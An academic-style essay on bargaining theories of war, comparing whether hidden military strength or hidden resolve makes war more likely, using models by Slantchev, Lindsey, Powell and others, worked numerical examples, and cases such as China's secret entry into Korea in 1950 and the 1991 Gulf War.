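Fearon argued that mobilising troops to show resolve costs too little to deter a state from bluffing. Slantchev replies that mobilising also raises the state's chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. Mobilising therefore both sinks a cost and ties the state's hands.

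In Slantchev's model, state A holds a territory that state B may want, and A does not know how much B values it. A first raises forces at some cost. B sees them and either gives up or raises its own. If B raises forces, A concedes or resists, and if A resists, B attacks or backs down. The chance of winning depends mainly on the ratio of the two forces, measured by their cost.

In both of his numerical examples, A values the territory at 0.6 and fighting costs A 0.2. B could value the territory at anything from 0 to 1. If fighting would cost B 0.35, A raises a force of only 0.07. B gives up if it values the territory at less than 0.33. Otherwise it raises a force of 0.33 and A concedes, even though 13 per cent of the Bs that mobilise are bluffing.

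If fighting would cost B only 0.01, A raises a force of 0.25, and the outcome depends on how much B values the territory:

- Below 0.36, B gives up.
- Above 0.55, B raises a force of 0.50 and A concedes.
- In between, B raises a smaller force and the two fight. The chance of this is 19 per cent.

For example, a B that values the territory at 0.45 would lose by spending 0.50 to make A concede. It does better to spend about 0.08 and fight with a one-in-four chance of winning, which leaves it slightly ahead on average. A can tell B's resolve, meaning how much B values the territory, exactly from the size of B's force. War still follows because A has already armed well enough to prefer fighting to conceding. This is partly because the model gives the whole territory to one side. If A and B could divide it, they would have a better option than war at this point.

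The largest forces in the model lead to peace because they make one side give up. Slantchev concludes that arms build-ups do not necessarily make a crisis more dangerous. In the model, however, A cannot add to its forces after seeing B's. If it could, B might have a reason to hide its own.

### Why a strong state may pretend to be weak

In the capability case from the first section, B's war payoff is again 0.5 or 0.3, this time depending on whether B is strong or weak. If A could not respond, the dangerous troop movement would separate the two types as before. But suppose that A, once warned, can prepare in a way that cuts a strong B's war payoff to 0.4 and leaves a weak B's unchanged. A strong B then expects 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.475 from the movement, less than the 0.5 it would get by refusing A's offer and fighting with its strength still secret. A less dangerous signal would not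 help, because signaling is worthwhile for a strong B only if the risk of war is at most a third, and a weak B would copy the signal at any risk below 0.4.

Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* uses the Korean War to show how a state might hide its strength. In the autumn of 1950, the American government had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel or unify Korea by force. It looked for signs that China would intervene and found few. For example, China had not prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. In late November, American commanders thought that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had secretly moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They took mountain roads and hid by day, and units that had to march in daylight had orders to freeze if an aircraft appeared. Their counter-attack shattered the offensive that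 General MacArthur had launched on 24 November.

Schelling found China's secret entry into the Korean War hard to explain, because entering openly and early might have persuaded the United Nations forces to stop their advance. Slantchev points out that openness would have hurt China if it had failed to deter, because American aircraft could have destroyed the Chinese troops before they fought, and Washington might have put more effort into the war.

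In his model, B knows its own strength and demands a share of the good. If A refuses, they go to war, but A first decides whether to pay for extra forces. Suppose war costs each side 0.05, extra forces cost A another 0.1, and B's chance of winning is as follows:

| | A is unprepared | A is prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Strong B | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Weak B | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Preparing lowers a strong B's chance of winning by 0.2, which is worth the 0.1 that A gives up to prepare. It lowers a weak B's chance by only 0.05, which is not worth it. A should therefore prepare only if it thinks the probability that B is strong is above a third.

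During the talks, a strong B wants A to know it is strong, because A will then concede more. But if the talks fail, B wants A to think it is weak, because A will then go to war unprepared.

Suppose A initially thinks that B is equally likely to be strong or weak. In one equilibrium, a weak B always demands 0.55, while a strong B demands 0.85 half the time and 0.55 the other half. Both demands are worth the same to a strong B:

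| Strong B's demand | B's payoff if A accepts | Chance that A refuses | B's payoff if A refuses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 (A prepares) | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.85 (A does not prepare) | 0.70 |

When a strong B makes the modest demand of 0.55, it hopes that A will refuse, because it would get more from fighting even a prepared A than from the deal. A strong B uses the demand as a lure only when this is true. In other versions of the model, A always accepts the modest demand, and a strong B makes it to avoid a war with a prepared opponent.

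If strong Bs always demanded 0.85, A could treat a demand for 0.55 as proof of weakness. Because some strong Bs also demand 0.55, A can conclude only that the probability of facing a strong B has fallen from a half to a third. Similarly, a rival that could have made a show of force and did not may still be strong, so its silence is less reassuring. The American reading of China in 1950 was reasonable only if strong states always signal their strength.

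A strong state does not hide its strength more often when surprise is worth more. Suppose A's preparations lowered a strong B's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.6. A would then prepare whenever it thought the probability that B was strong was above a fifth. To keep A off its guard, a strong B could pretend to be weak only a quarter of the time, instead of half. Slantchev proves this more generally, and also finds that hiding is more common when preparing is expensive.

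Slantchev warns that feints also make the opponent's signals less informative. Suppose B uses a feint to make A confident, and A then takes risks to show that it will not back down. B cannot treat those risks as evidence that A is strong, because B knows that it caused A's confidence.

The Korean War is more useful as an illustration of the model than as a test of it. Some historians think China's threats were credible and Washington dismissed them by mistake. Others think China wanted the war. Slantchev rejects both views, though he accepts that the United States may have been impossible to deter by the time Mao made up his mind.

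### Uncertainty that states create

In Slantchev's model, chance makes B strong or weak, and B then decides what to show. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) let states choose their strength. Two states start with no private information, choose how much to invest in their armed forces, and then bargain. In a large class of models, each state has a reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has invested, even though this creates a risk of war.

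Suppose A were sure that B had built a large army, and so made B a generous offer. B could secretly build a smaller army, save money and still get the offer. If A were sure that B's army was small and offered little, B might do better by secretly building a large one and fighting. B's choice therefore has to be hard to predict. Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of forces. If they are right, better intelligence may not remove uncertainty about capability for long, because states have a reason to create more.

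Secrecy about arming can also provoke rivals into a war to stop the arming. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an article he wrote with Debs about military investments large enough to shift the balance of power quickly. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, there is never a war, because a state does not invest if it knows they would attack to stop it. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about whether the state is investing.

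### Cheap proof and its military price

One objection is that states can often prove their strength easily. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives an example from the American Civil War. In September 1862, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a much smaller Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already refused to surrender to a smaller force. He suspected a bluff and asked to see the army. A Confederate general rode with him along the lines and let him count the guns, and Wilder surrendered.

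At the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, the British let the French commander meet captured officers from the force that had failed to relieve him. During difficult negotiations in 1887, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms.

In most models, proof this easy to provide would remove the danger. Strong states would provide it, rivals would conclude that any state that didn't was weak, and no state could bluff. Lindsey shows that this holds in Slantchev's model. In the example above, a strong B that could prove its strength would demand 0.85 and get it, instead of averaging 0.70. Lindsey also reports that war disappears from Meirowitz and Sartori's model if states can reveal their forces perfectly.

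He adds that a state could keep its army hidden until the rival had no time to respond, then reveal it and take the better deal. If the rival could concede, rearm and reopen the settlement later, the obstacle would be a commitment problem.

Yet states that could prove their strength still keep it secret, and Lindsey's explanation is the military price of disclosure. His model concerns how a state plans to use its forces, when both sides know how large those forces are. Take a simplified version in which B can attack A by a direct route or an indirect one, and A can guard only one of them well. A strong B has found a good way to attack by the indirect route, and a weak B has not. B's chance of winning is as follows:

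| | A guards the direct route | A guards the indirect route |
|---|---|---|
| Strong B, indirect attack | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Strong B, direct attack | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weak B, direct attack | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weak B, indirect attack | 0.2 | 0.1 |

War reduces each side's payoff by 0.08. B can prove to A whether it is strong or weak, with no direct loss of payoff. If it does, A would guard the correct route in a war, and the two sides settle and share equally the payoff that war would have destroyed. A strong B then gets 0.4 and a weak B gets 0.2.

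Suppose A thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that B is strong. In equilibrium, A guards the direct route 60 per cent of the time. A strong B that says nothing and attacks has a 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 chance of winning. Subtracting 0.08 for its losses in the war leaves it with 0.56, which is more than the 0.4 it could get by revealing its strength.

Weak Bs sometimes fight too. A leaves the direct route poorly defended 40 per cent of the time to guard against a strong B, so attacking is worth 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.2 to a weak B, the same as it would get by admitting its weakness. In a hundred such crises there would be about fifteen wars, ten of them with a weak B. A could prevent them all by offering every B 0.32 at the start, but most Bs would settle for 0.2, so A prefers to risk war.

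The main difference from earlier models is that overestimating a rival can also lead to war. Lindsey gives the example of 1756, when the British government greatly overestimated the danger of a French invasion across the Channel. It kept ships and troops at home and left Minorca weakly defended. The French had no troop transports in the Channel ports, but they kept pretending to prepare for an invasion, then took the island.

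His other case is the Gulf War. Iraqi leaders expected an attack straight into Kuwait that would cause thousands of American casualties and force the United States to negotiate. American planners also expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct attack, so they planned to go around the Iraqi flank through the desert, where they expected 3,000 to 5,000. The plan depended on satellite navigation and on the desert being passable, and the United States could easily have demonstrated both. Most of the navigation units were commercial products, and Iraq controlled the desert and could have sent a few vehicles to test it. But demonstrating this would have led Iraq to move its troops.

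Trager also uses the same war as an example of a state making its resolve clear. In February 1991 the United States demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait within seven days, although Iraq had offered to leave in 21. Iraq was unlikely to agree because it could not have removed its equipment in seven days, and Trager argues that Iraqi leaders could infer that the United States would fight rather than accept the longer timetable. The United States therefore had good reason to show that it would attack but hide where. The case is weaker evidence that secrecy caused the war because, as Trager notes, a main American goal by then was to weaken Iraq's army, and disclosing the plan might not have produced a deal that achieved this.

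Lindsey also cites Barton Whaley's survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968. In nearly three-quarters of them, the surprise was about the place or direction of the attack. This supports Lindsey's focus on plans, but the survey leaves out crises in which one side revealed its strength and the other gave way, so we can't use it to estimate how often states choose disclosure.

Whether a state benefits from an easy way to prove its strength seems to depend on what the rival could do with the information. Wilder was already surrounded, and the French commander at Niagara had already lost his reinforcements, so neither could use the information to improve his position. China's army in 1950 and the American flank attack in 1991 would both have lost much of their value if the enemy had known about them. The atomic bomb in 1945 was an intermediate case. It would still have been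 a powerful weapon if Japan had known about it, but American officials decided against demonstrating it first, partly because Japan might have moved prisoners of war to the likely targets or concentrated its fighters against the bombers. States can therefore prove strength that a rival has no time or means to counter, but they have most reason to hide strength that depends on surprise.

Arms control faces the same difficulty in peacetime. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes, argue that an inspector must see enough to be sure that a state is complying but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. It is less severe if a state can keep what inspectors need to see separate from what it needs to hide. *The Manhattan Trap*, for instance, suggests that a treaty on advanced AI would expose fewer secrets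 if states did not train such systems at the sites where they run military ones.

Showing resolve can also hurt a state militarily because, as Slantchev notes, a rival that believes a threat has a reason to prepare for war. He thinks democracies may suffer from this, since public debate makes it hard for their leaders to hide whether they are willing to fight. In his model, a resolved leader who cannot feign weakness has to run a greater risk of war to get the same terms, and an unresolved leader gets worse terms.

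Revealing capability usually helps an opponent more than revealing resolve does. If A learns that B will fight, it knows to prepare, but if it learns B's plan, it also knows how. Sometimes, though, a state can't show resolve without revealing capability. In 1950 American officials doubted that China was willing to fight, and the best evidence of its willingness was the army it was hiding.

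## The case that resolve is harder to know

Some scholars think resolve is what governments are most likely to misjudge about a rival. They can photograph, count and inspect a rival's army, and watch it fight in other wars, but resolve lies in the minds of a few leaders and can shift with their politics. In the autumn of 1950, better reconnaissance might have found China's army in the mountains of North Korea, but it would not have shown how many men Mao was prepared to lose there.

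### What a rival can observe

This view draws support from the principle, which Fearon takes from Harsanyi, that rational governments with the same information must agree on the odds of victory. If so, enough shared evidence would end any rational disagreement about the odds. Satellites, defectors and inspectors can supply part of that evidence without the rival's consent.

The principle helps much less with resolve. A would need evidence of how much B's leaders value the territory and how much suffering they would accept for it. Those leaders have a reason to exaggerate both, and inspectors cannot check their claims.

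Leaders may not even know their own resolve exactly. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models an escalating confrontation in which each of two parties has only a private signal of what prevailing would be worth to it. No new signals arrive later, but each party sees how far the confrontation has escalated, and that nobody has conceded and no disaster has happened. A party can therefore learn about its rival's stakes only by staying in and risking disaster.

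Resolve can also change faster than forces. If a new government values a disputed territory half as much as the old one did, the state's cost of war in the bargaining model doubles on the day the new government takes office. The army and the probability of victory stay the same.

Even a perfect count of forces does not show what they are for. The IGCC essay cites Robert Jervis's 1978 argument that a state watching its rival arm may be unable to tell whether the rival is defending itself or preparing to attack. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, goes further and argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, claims that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers are benign, even in supposed cases of mutual trust such as Germany and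 Russia in the Bismarck era.

Intentions are broader than resolve, since a state may be determined to keep what it has without wanting anything more. Rosato's standard is also demanding, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) responded to him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* In the bargaining models, A needs only a rough probability about B, not confidence, to decide what to offer, and a government could have one even if Rosato were right.

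Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, used 30,000 documents to study how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's. She found strong support for the thesis that leaders and intelligence agencies attend selectively to evidence, and mixed support for the theses that they infer intentions from a rival's behaviour or from its capabilities. According to Global Policy's *Book Review* of her *Knowing the Adversary*, agencies judging a rival's intentions tend to give priority to data on its military capabilities because these are relatively easy to monitor and quantify. What leaders find informative depends on their own theories about the adversary. Force counts can be easy to collect, however, and still be a poor guide to who would win.

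Misjudged resolve is also a standard explanation for many wars. Fearon lists several examples: Hitler misjudged whether Britain and France would resist his drive to the east, Japan misjudged in 1941 whether the United States would fight a long war, and North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend the South. Fearon reports these as other people's explanations and does not test them. The list also contains only wars, so it can't show how often governments misjudge resolve without a war following.

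He also describes wars that states fight partly to show resolve. A state that backs down once may invite further demands, so it may prefer a costly war now. Some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A small people such as the Finns or the Chechens may fight a war they expect to lose in order to become known as hard to subjugate. If resolve were easy to verify, these wars would achieve much less.

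### What a battle teaches

Robert Powell compared the two kinds of uncertainty in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004). Baliga and Sjöström (2023) summarise his model in *Long Wars*. As in Fearon and Jin's model, A makes repeated offers and keeps to any that B accepts, but here the fighting consists of separate battles. Either side may collapse in any battle and lose everything. In one version only B knows its cost of fighting, and in the other only B knows its probability of collapse.

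Powell's model allows for a range of types. Fearon and Jin's simpler version, with two types and one offer before each battle, is enough to show how learning about capability differs from learning about resolve. Suppose A starts out 75 per cent sure that B is weak or, in the resolve case, unresolved.

- **Hidden strength.** In each battle A collapses with probability 0.3, a strong B with probability 0.2 and a weak B with probability 0.45. Fighting to the finish costs each side 0.05 on average, from whatever point they start.
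- **Hidden resolve.** B collapses with probability 0.2 whatever its type. Fighting to the finish costs a resolved B 0.05, an unresolved B 0.25 and A 0.05.

In both cases, B expects 0.55 from fighting to the finish if it is strong or resolved and 0.35 if it is not. Using Fearon and Jin's method, the talks go as follows if B keeps refusing and both sides survive each battle:

| | Hidden strength | Hidden resolve |
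|---|---|---|
| A's first offer to B | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Chance that B is weak or unresolved, after it refuses | 40% | 33% |
| The same chance after a battle that both survive | 25% | 33% |
| A's second offer | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Chance that B is weak or unresolved, after it refuses | 0% | 0% |
| A's third offer, after a second battle | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A raises its offers because each refusal makes it more likely that B is strong or resolved. A sets every offer except the last so that a weak B does equally well by accepting it or by fighting one more battle for the next. A weak B that refuses the second offer has only a one in four chance of reaching the third, because one side usually collapses first. Holding out is therefore worth 0.35 + 0.25 × (0.55 − 0.35) = 0.40. An unresolved B fights as well as a resolved one and reaches the next offer half the time, so A has to offer it 0.45.

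A learns from the battles themselves only when it is uncertain about B's strength. A strong B is twice as likely as a weak one to come through a battle with the war still undecided, so if that happens in the first battle, A's estimate of the chance that B is weak falls from 40 per cent to 25. A resolved B and an unresolved B do equally well in battle, so A can learn about B's resolve only from the offers B refuses, and B can refuse an offer in order to mislead A.

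Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, distinguishes the battlefield, which neither side can manipulate, from the bargaining table, which both can. In his model, the two sides take turns making offers, and one of them does not know how likely it is to win each battle. Battles are a noisy source of information, since a weak army sometimes wins. In equilibrium, the uninformed side learns more from the offers its rival makes and rejects than from the fighting. The distinction therefore matters less than it seems, because even when the hidden fact is military, most of the evidence comes from the source that a state can manipulate.

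### Making peace without learning

Powell also considers the case where A can make many offers before the first battle. Fearon and Jin report that his result is close to theirs, in that battles disappear if B hides only its cost of fighting, but A and B may still have to fight at least once if B hides its strength.

The numbers above show why. If resolve is hidden, an unresolved B will wait for the 0.55 that a resolved B would get, as the Coase conjecture implies. A can give either type 0.55 and keep 0.45, which is more than the 0.35 it expects from war. If strength is hidden, a weak B can also wait for 0.55, but A expects 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.50 from fighting, which is more than the 0.45 it would keep. A will therefore not offer 0.55 until something, such as a battle that both sides survive, lowers its estimate of the chance that B is weak.

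In the resolve case, A makes peace without ever finding out how resolved B is, because B would accept a generous offer however resolved it is. This is the main difficulty for the argument that uncertainty about resolve is more dangerous because resolve is harder to observe. A may be able to count B's forces but not measure B's resolve, and still be better protected against a mistake about resolve than against one about capability.

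To get this protection, A gives up 0.55 to a rival that might have taken 0.35. The protection depends on B being unable to build up forces between offers and on A being able to make new offers quickly. If diplomacy is slow, or if a leader who raises an offer looks weak at home, A may try a lower offer first and risk a battle.

### When the rival's aims are hidden

A generous offer works less well if A does not know how much B wants. In *Slow to Learn* (2018), William Spaniel and Peter Bils find that in a single negotiation, doubt about how far a rival wants to conquer looks exactly like doubt about the odds of victory. But when the two sides can bargain and fight at the same time, doubt about the rival's aims produces longer wars.

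Suppose B would win a war with probability 0.6. An ambitious B wants the whole territory, while a limited B wants only two-thirds of it and would leave the rest to A even after a complete victory. An ambitious B expects to gain 0.6 of the territory from war, and a limited B expects to gain 0.4 (0.6 × 2/3). A expects to lose the same shares. After subtracting the costs of war, both sides' payoffs are the same as with a strong and a weak B. In a single negotiation, A therefore faces the same choice between a safe offer and a risky one as when it is unsure of B's strength.

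The two cases differ once fighting starts. A weak B is more likely than a strong one to collapse in each battle, so delay hurts it more, and A can use this to get it to settle. An ambitious B and one with limited aims have the same army and suffer the same losses from fighting, so delay hurts them equally. Spaniel and Bils argue that this is why wars last longer when B's aims are hidden. In the example, hidden aims raise the maximum number of battles from two to three and the chance of at least one battle from 42 to 50 per cent.

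Hidden aims combine a difficulty from each of the other two cases. As with hidden resolve, B's two types do equally well in battle, so A cannot learn from the fighting which one it faces. As with hidden strength, A's own war payoff depends on B's type, so A will not simply offer what the most demanding type wants. This is probably the best formal support for the view that what leaders want is harder to learn than what their armies can do. But it applies to only one kind of hidden preference, because B's hidden willingness to bear costs does not change what A would lose in a war.

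### Preventing a war and ending one

Slantchev concludes that states can resolve uncertainty about the distribution of power only after a war has begun, when battles teach them about each other's strength, and that bargaining beforehand can never remove the risk of war. In his model, a state with no hope of victory can also gain from attacking a stronger one. If the stronger state slightly overestimates the weaker one, a short war and a settlement may leave the weaker state better off. The stronger state's mistake causes the war, though quick learning soon ends it.

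So Powell's comparison and *Slow to Learn* are about how long wars last and how they end. The argument that governments can count forces but cannot read minds is about what they can know beforehand, and so about whether wars start. Someone could accept that a war reveals strength faster than aims and still think that hidden strength starts more wars. Powell also proposed a way to tell the two kinds of war apart in the historical record.

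Learning about strength through fighting may not be quick either. Fearon pointed out that battles in Powell's model take a fixed amount of time, which could explain why some fighting is unavoidable in it. Baliga and Sjöström let the time between offers shrink towards zero and still find a minimum amount of fighting. The state making offers waits to make one that a strong opponent would accept until its opponent has survived long enough to seem strong.

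In this example, A has about a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in each year of war, a weak B would last two years on average, and a strong B never collapses. While they fight, each side gets 30 per cent of the territory's yearly value, and both discount the future at 5 per cent a year. A again starts out 75 per cent sure that B is weak. By Baliga and Sjöström's formula, a strong B has at least a 68 per cent chance of having to fight for a year or more, and at least a 43 per cent chance of having to fight for two years or more. These minimums hold however fast A can make offers and in every equilibrium of the model.

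The strength A is trying to learn may also change during the war. In *Rational Quagmires*, Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman model a government that is unsure how strong a rebel group is while the fighting wears the rebels down. The government may keep fighting after early failures because it has become more optimistic. Reducing the government's uncertainty can make war more likely.

Governments also cannot always count each other's forces before a war. Meirowitz and Sartori argue that states deliberately keep each other guessing about their military capacity, and Lindsey's cases show that a state may keep its strength secret even when it could easily prove it. A count also gives little information about quality. Russia's mistake about Japan in 1904 was largely about an untested army, and an accurate count of Japanese divisions would not have corrected it. Fearon notes that a rising state may seek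 a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. Strength can therefore be as hard to prove in peacetime as resolve.

Weapons that nobody has used in battle are the hardest to judge. Fearon finds it entirely plausible that military analysts in different countries may look at the same technologies and tactics and reach different conclusions, because the world is complicated and people reason about it imperfectly. He excludes such disagreements from his rational explanation of war. Harsanyi's principle does not guarantee that real governments will agree just because they have counted the same missiles.

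An untested weapon does not have to make bargaining harder. If both sides make the same guess about how well it works, they agree on the odds and can still reach a settlement. The danger is greater when the weapon's owner has run trials that its rival has not seen, because the rival may refuse terms it would have accepted if it had known the results.

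## The case that it matters more who is informed and who makes the offer

A state that has secretly tested a weapon may either make the offer in a crisis or receive it. Several models suggest that its role can matter as much as whether the secret concerns capability or resolve. If they are right, which kind of uncertainty is more dangerous depends on who knows what, who makes the offer, and how destructive a war would be.

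### A's best offer in the two cases

In the two cases set out at the beginning, B's war payoff is 0.5 if it is strong or resolved and 0.3 if it is weak or unresolved. A can safely offer B 0.5, which either type accepts, and keep the other 0.5. Or A can risk war by offering 0.3. A weak or unresolved B accepts this, which leaves A with 0.7, but a strong or resolved B fights. A's payoff from that war is 0.4 if B is resolved and only 0.3 if B is strong.

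Let *q* be the chance that B is the weak or unresolved type. A does better by gambling if:

- in the resolve case, 0.7*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) > 0.5, which means *q* > 1/3
- in the capability case, 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) > 0.5, which means *q* > 1/2

If *q* is 0.4 and B's resolve is hidden, A makes an offer that B may refuse, and the risk of war is 60 per cent. If B's strength is hidden instead, A makes an offer that B is sure to accept, and there is no war. A is more cautious here because only a strong B would refuse a low offer, and that is the type A least wants to fight. A would have better odds against a weak B, but a weak B would accept the low offer, so the two would never fight.

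A's extra caution disappears as the cost of war falls. The table gives the value of *q* above which A gambles. In the resolve case, B's cost is either zero or twice the figure in the first column, so its average cost equals A's.

| Each side's average cost of war | Resolve hidden | Capability hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.05 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.02 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

When B's resolve is hidden, lower war costs also make the two types of B more alike, so A gains less from a successful gamble. Hidden strength shifts the odds by 0.2 whatever the cost of war, so lower costs leave A with as much to gain and less to lose. At a cost of 0.02, A would gamble on hidden strength even if B were strong four times out of five. This fits Fey and Ramsay's finding that hidden strength is the harder problem below the cost threshold. At higher costs, hidden resolve is the harder problem in the single-offer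 model.

### When A sets the rules

Fey and Ramsay proved that some procedure always keeps the peace if states' only private information is their costs of war. But a government may refuse mediation and impose its own procedure. In *Crisis Bargaining without Mediation*, an early version of the article on bargaining power, Leventoğlu (2011) works out which procedure such a government would choose. That government sets the rules but may still be the weaker side in battle.

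By the revelation principle, A need only consider schemes in which B reports its type honestly. Leventoğlu finds that the best of these for A has the same outcome as a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. So the offers worked out above are the best A can do under any procedure.

Hidden resolve therefore brings back the risk-return trade-off. In Leventoğlu's example, a good is worth 20 and each side has an even chance of victory. War costs A 2 and costs B either 1 or 5, with equal probability. An arbitrator's even split would give A 10. If A makes the offer instead, it can offer B 9, which both types would accept, and be sure of 11. It can also offer 5, which only the high-cost type would accept, and average 11.5. A's best choice carries a one-in-two risk of war, even though the arbitrator's split would avoid it.

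Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, reach a similar conclusion. They find that however complex a negotiation is, some take-it-or-leave-it offer leads to the same risk of war and the same distribution of benefits, so a state that could choose the procedure would choose an ultimatum or something equivalent. (The mediator who cut the risk of war to one in ten in an earlier example drew lots, which no single offer can reproduce.)

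A state does not always have this much control. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, let the two sides exchange offers and counteroffers, and find that they can reach a peaceful agreement if the dissatisfied state is not too impatient. An ultimatum is dangerous partly because B cannot make a counteroffer.

### When A has the secret

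If A's own cost of war is secret, A still chooses the same procedure, because its cost does not affect what B would get from fighting. If nothing else is secret, A offers B exactly B's war payoff and there is no war.

Hidden capability is different, because what A knows about the odds also determines what B should accept. Suppose A knows whether its chance of winning is 0.4 or 0.6, B does not, and war costs each side 0.1. B will try to infer A's chance of winning from whatever A proposes.

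In one outcome that Leventoğlu describes, a weak A offers B 0.5 and keeps the peace, while a strong A offers only 0.3 and accepts a one-in-two chance of war. The risk of war makes the low offer believable, because a weak A would gain nothing by copying it. It would get 0.7 half the time and a war worth 0.3 the other half, which averages 0.5, the same as it gets safely by offering 0.5. A strong A averages 0.6, since war is worth 0.5 to it. A knows everything about B, so it runs the risk as a costly signal of its strength, not as a gamble on B's type.

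In an ordinary ultimatum, the risk of war can come from B, so A does not need a way to bind itself to a war that neither side has any reason to fight once B believes A is strong. B's war payoff against a strong A is exactly 0.3, so B loses nothing by refusing an offer of 0.3 half the time. An ultimatum also allows other outcomes, including some in which a weak A bluffs by making the low offer.

If A is more likely to be strong than weak, it does better by not revealing which it is. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that A is strong. Both types of A then offer B 0.38, which is B's expected payoff from war, and B accepts. If A is in fact weak, war would have been worth 0.5 to B, so B's ignorance leaves it worse off in that case but also avoids a war.

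The table compares the four possibilities. A always makes the offer, and the hidden type is strong or resolved with a probability of either 40 or 60 per cent.

| Secret | Risk of war if the chance is 40% | Risk of war if the chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| B's resolve | 40% | 60% |
| A's resolve | 0% | 0% |
| B's strength | 40% | 0% |
| A's strength | 20% | 0% |

Hidden strength can therefore cause war whichever side holds the secret, whereas hidden resolve causes war only if it belongs to the side receiving the offer. This supports the view that capability is the harder problem, but at these costs the riskiest secret in the table is B's resolve. The table also leaves out crises in which both sides know something about the odds. Leventoğlu conjectures, but does not prove, that A would then have both reasons to risk war: to get better terms from a weak B and to show its own strength.

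### Paying to learn one's own strength

In the models so far, B knows its own type from the start. In practice a government may have to find out its type, for example by testing weapons, including AI systems. Gibilisco and colleagues let B secretly pay to learn its strength or its costs before A makes its offer. A knows that B had the chance to learn, but not whether B took it or what B found.

Suppose B's war payoff could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, with all values equally likely, and each side loses 0.1 on average by fighting. If B cannot learn the actual value, neither side has private information. B expects 0.4 from war, so A offers 0.4, B accepts, and there is no war.

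But 0.4, the lowest offer an uninformed B would accept, also gives B the strongest reason to learn what war is worth. It leaves B undecided between accepting and fighting, so any news could change its decision. Half the time B would discover that war is worth more than the offer, by 0.05 on average, so learning is worth 0.025. If the offer were higher or lower, B would be surer whether to accept it, and learning would be worth less.

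If A thinks B has learned, it makes a better offer, to reduce the chance that B finds war more attractive. That offer may be good enough to make learning a waste of money. When learning is neither very cheap nor very expensive, B therefore learns only some of the time, and A cannot tell whether it is dealing with a B that knows its type. The formulas of Gibilisco and colleagues give these results:

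| Price of learning | B learns its costs | Risk of war | B learns its strength | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 100% | 25% | 83% | 17% |
| 0.016 | 77% | 31% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.024 | 68% | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.030 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

War is most likely at the highest price B would consider paying to learn. As the price rises towards that point, B learns less often, which alone would make war rarer. But A's offer also falls, from 0.45 or more in the top row to about 0.40 in the third, so more of the Bs that learn would rather fight. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that the lower offer always has a larger effect than the drop in learning. Making a rival's secret research more expensive could therefore increase the risk of war unless it stops the research altogether.

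When the type affects strength, B learns less often and war is no more likely in any row of the table. This is because A is more eager to avoid fighting a B that turns out to be strong, so it would raise its offer further if it thought B was informed, which leaves B with less to gain from learning. The table covers only wars that are costly compared with what B might discover.

In the opposite situation, war can start by a kind of accident. Suppose each side loses only 0.05 by fighting, and B's chance of winning, depending on its strength, is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A B that has not learned its strength expects 0.45 from war, and A would offer that much if it thought B had learned nothing. But A's best offer to a B that knows its strength is only 0.35, because an offer that satisfied the stronger Bs would give away too much. If learning reduces B's payoff by between 0.0125 and 0.05, B learns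 89 per cent of the time, and A sometimes offers 0.35. A B that has not learned turns this down and fights, although A would have offered it 0.45 had it known this. More learning would have helped, since a B that discovered it was weak would have accepted.

Gibilisco and colleagues doubt that a state could convincingly claim to be uninformed to get the better offer. They think a state would more plausibly publicise its exercises while concealing what it learned, which would help it whenever an informed state gets better terms.

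These results depend on B deciding whether to investigate before it sees A's offer, which suits a fast-moving crisis. If B could investigate after hearing the offer, as it might at a scheduled summit, A might offer a little more to persuade B not to. The model also assumes that A has nothing of its own to learn and that no information leaks from B.

### Whether more uncertainty means more war

When B's type affects only its strength, greater uncertainty in this model either leaves the risk of war unchanged or raises it, sometimes in jumps. When B's type affects only its costs, greater uncertainty can lower the risk, but only when uncertainty is large and learning is moderately costly. A then makes low offers, and as uncertainty grows, B has more reason to find out whether it should accept one.

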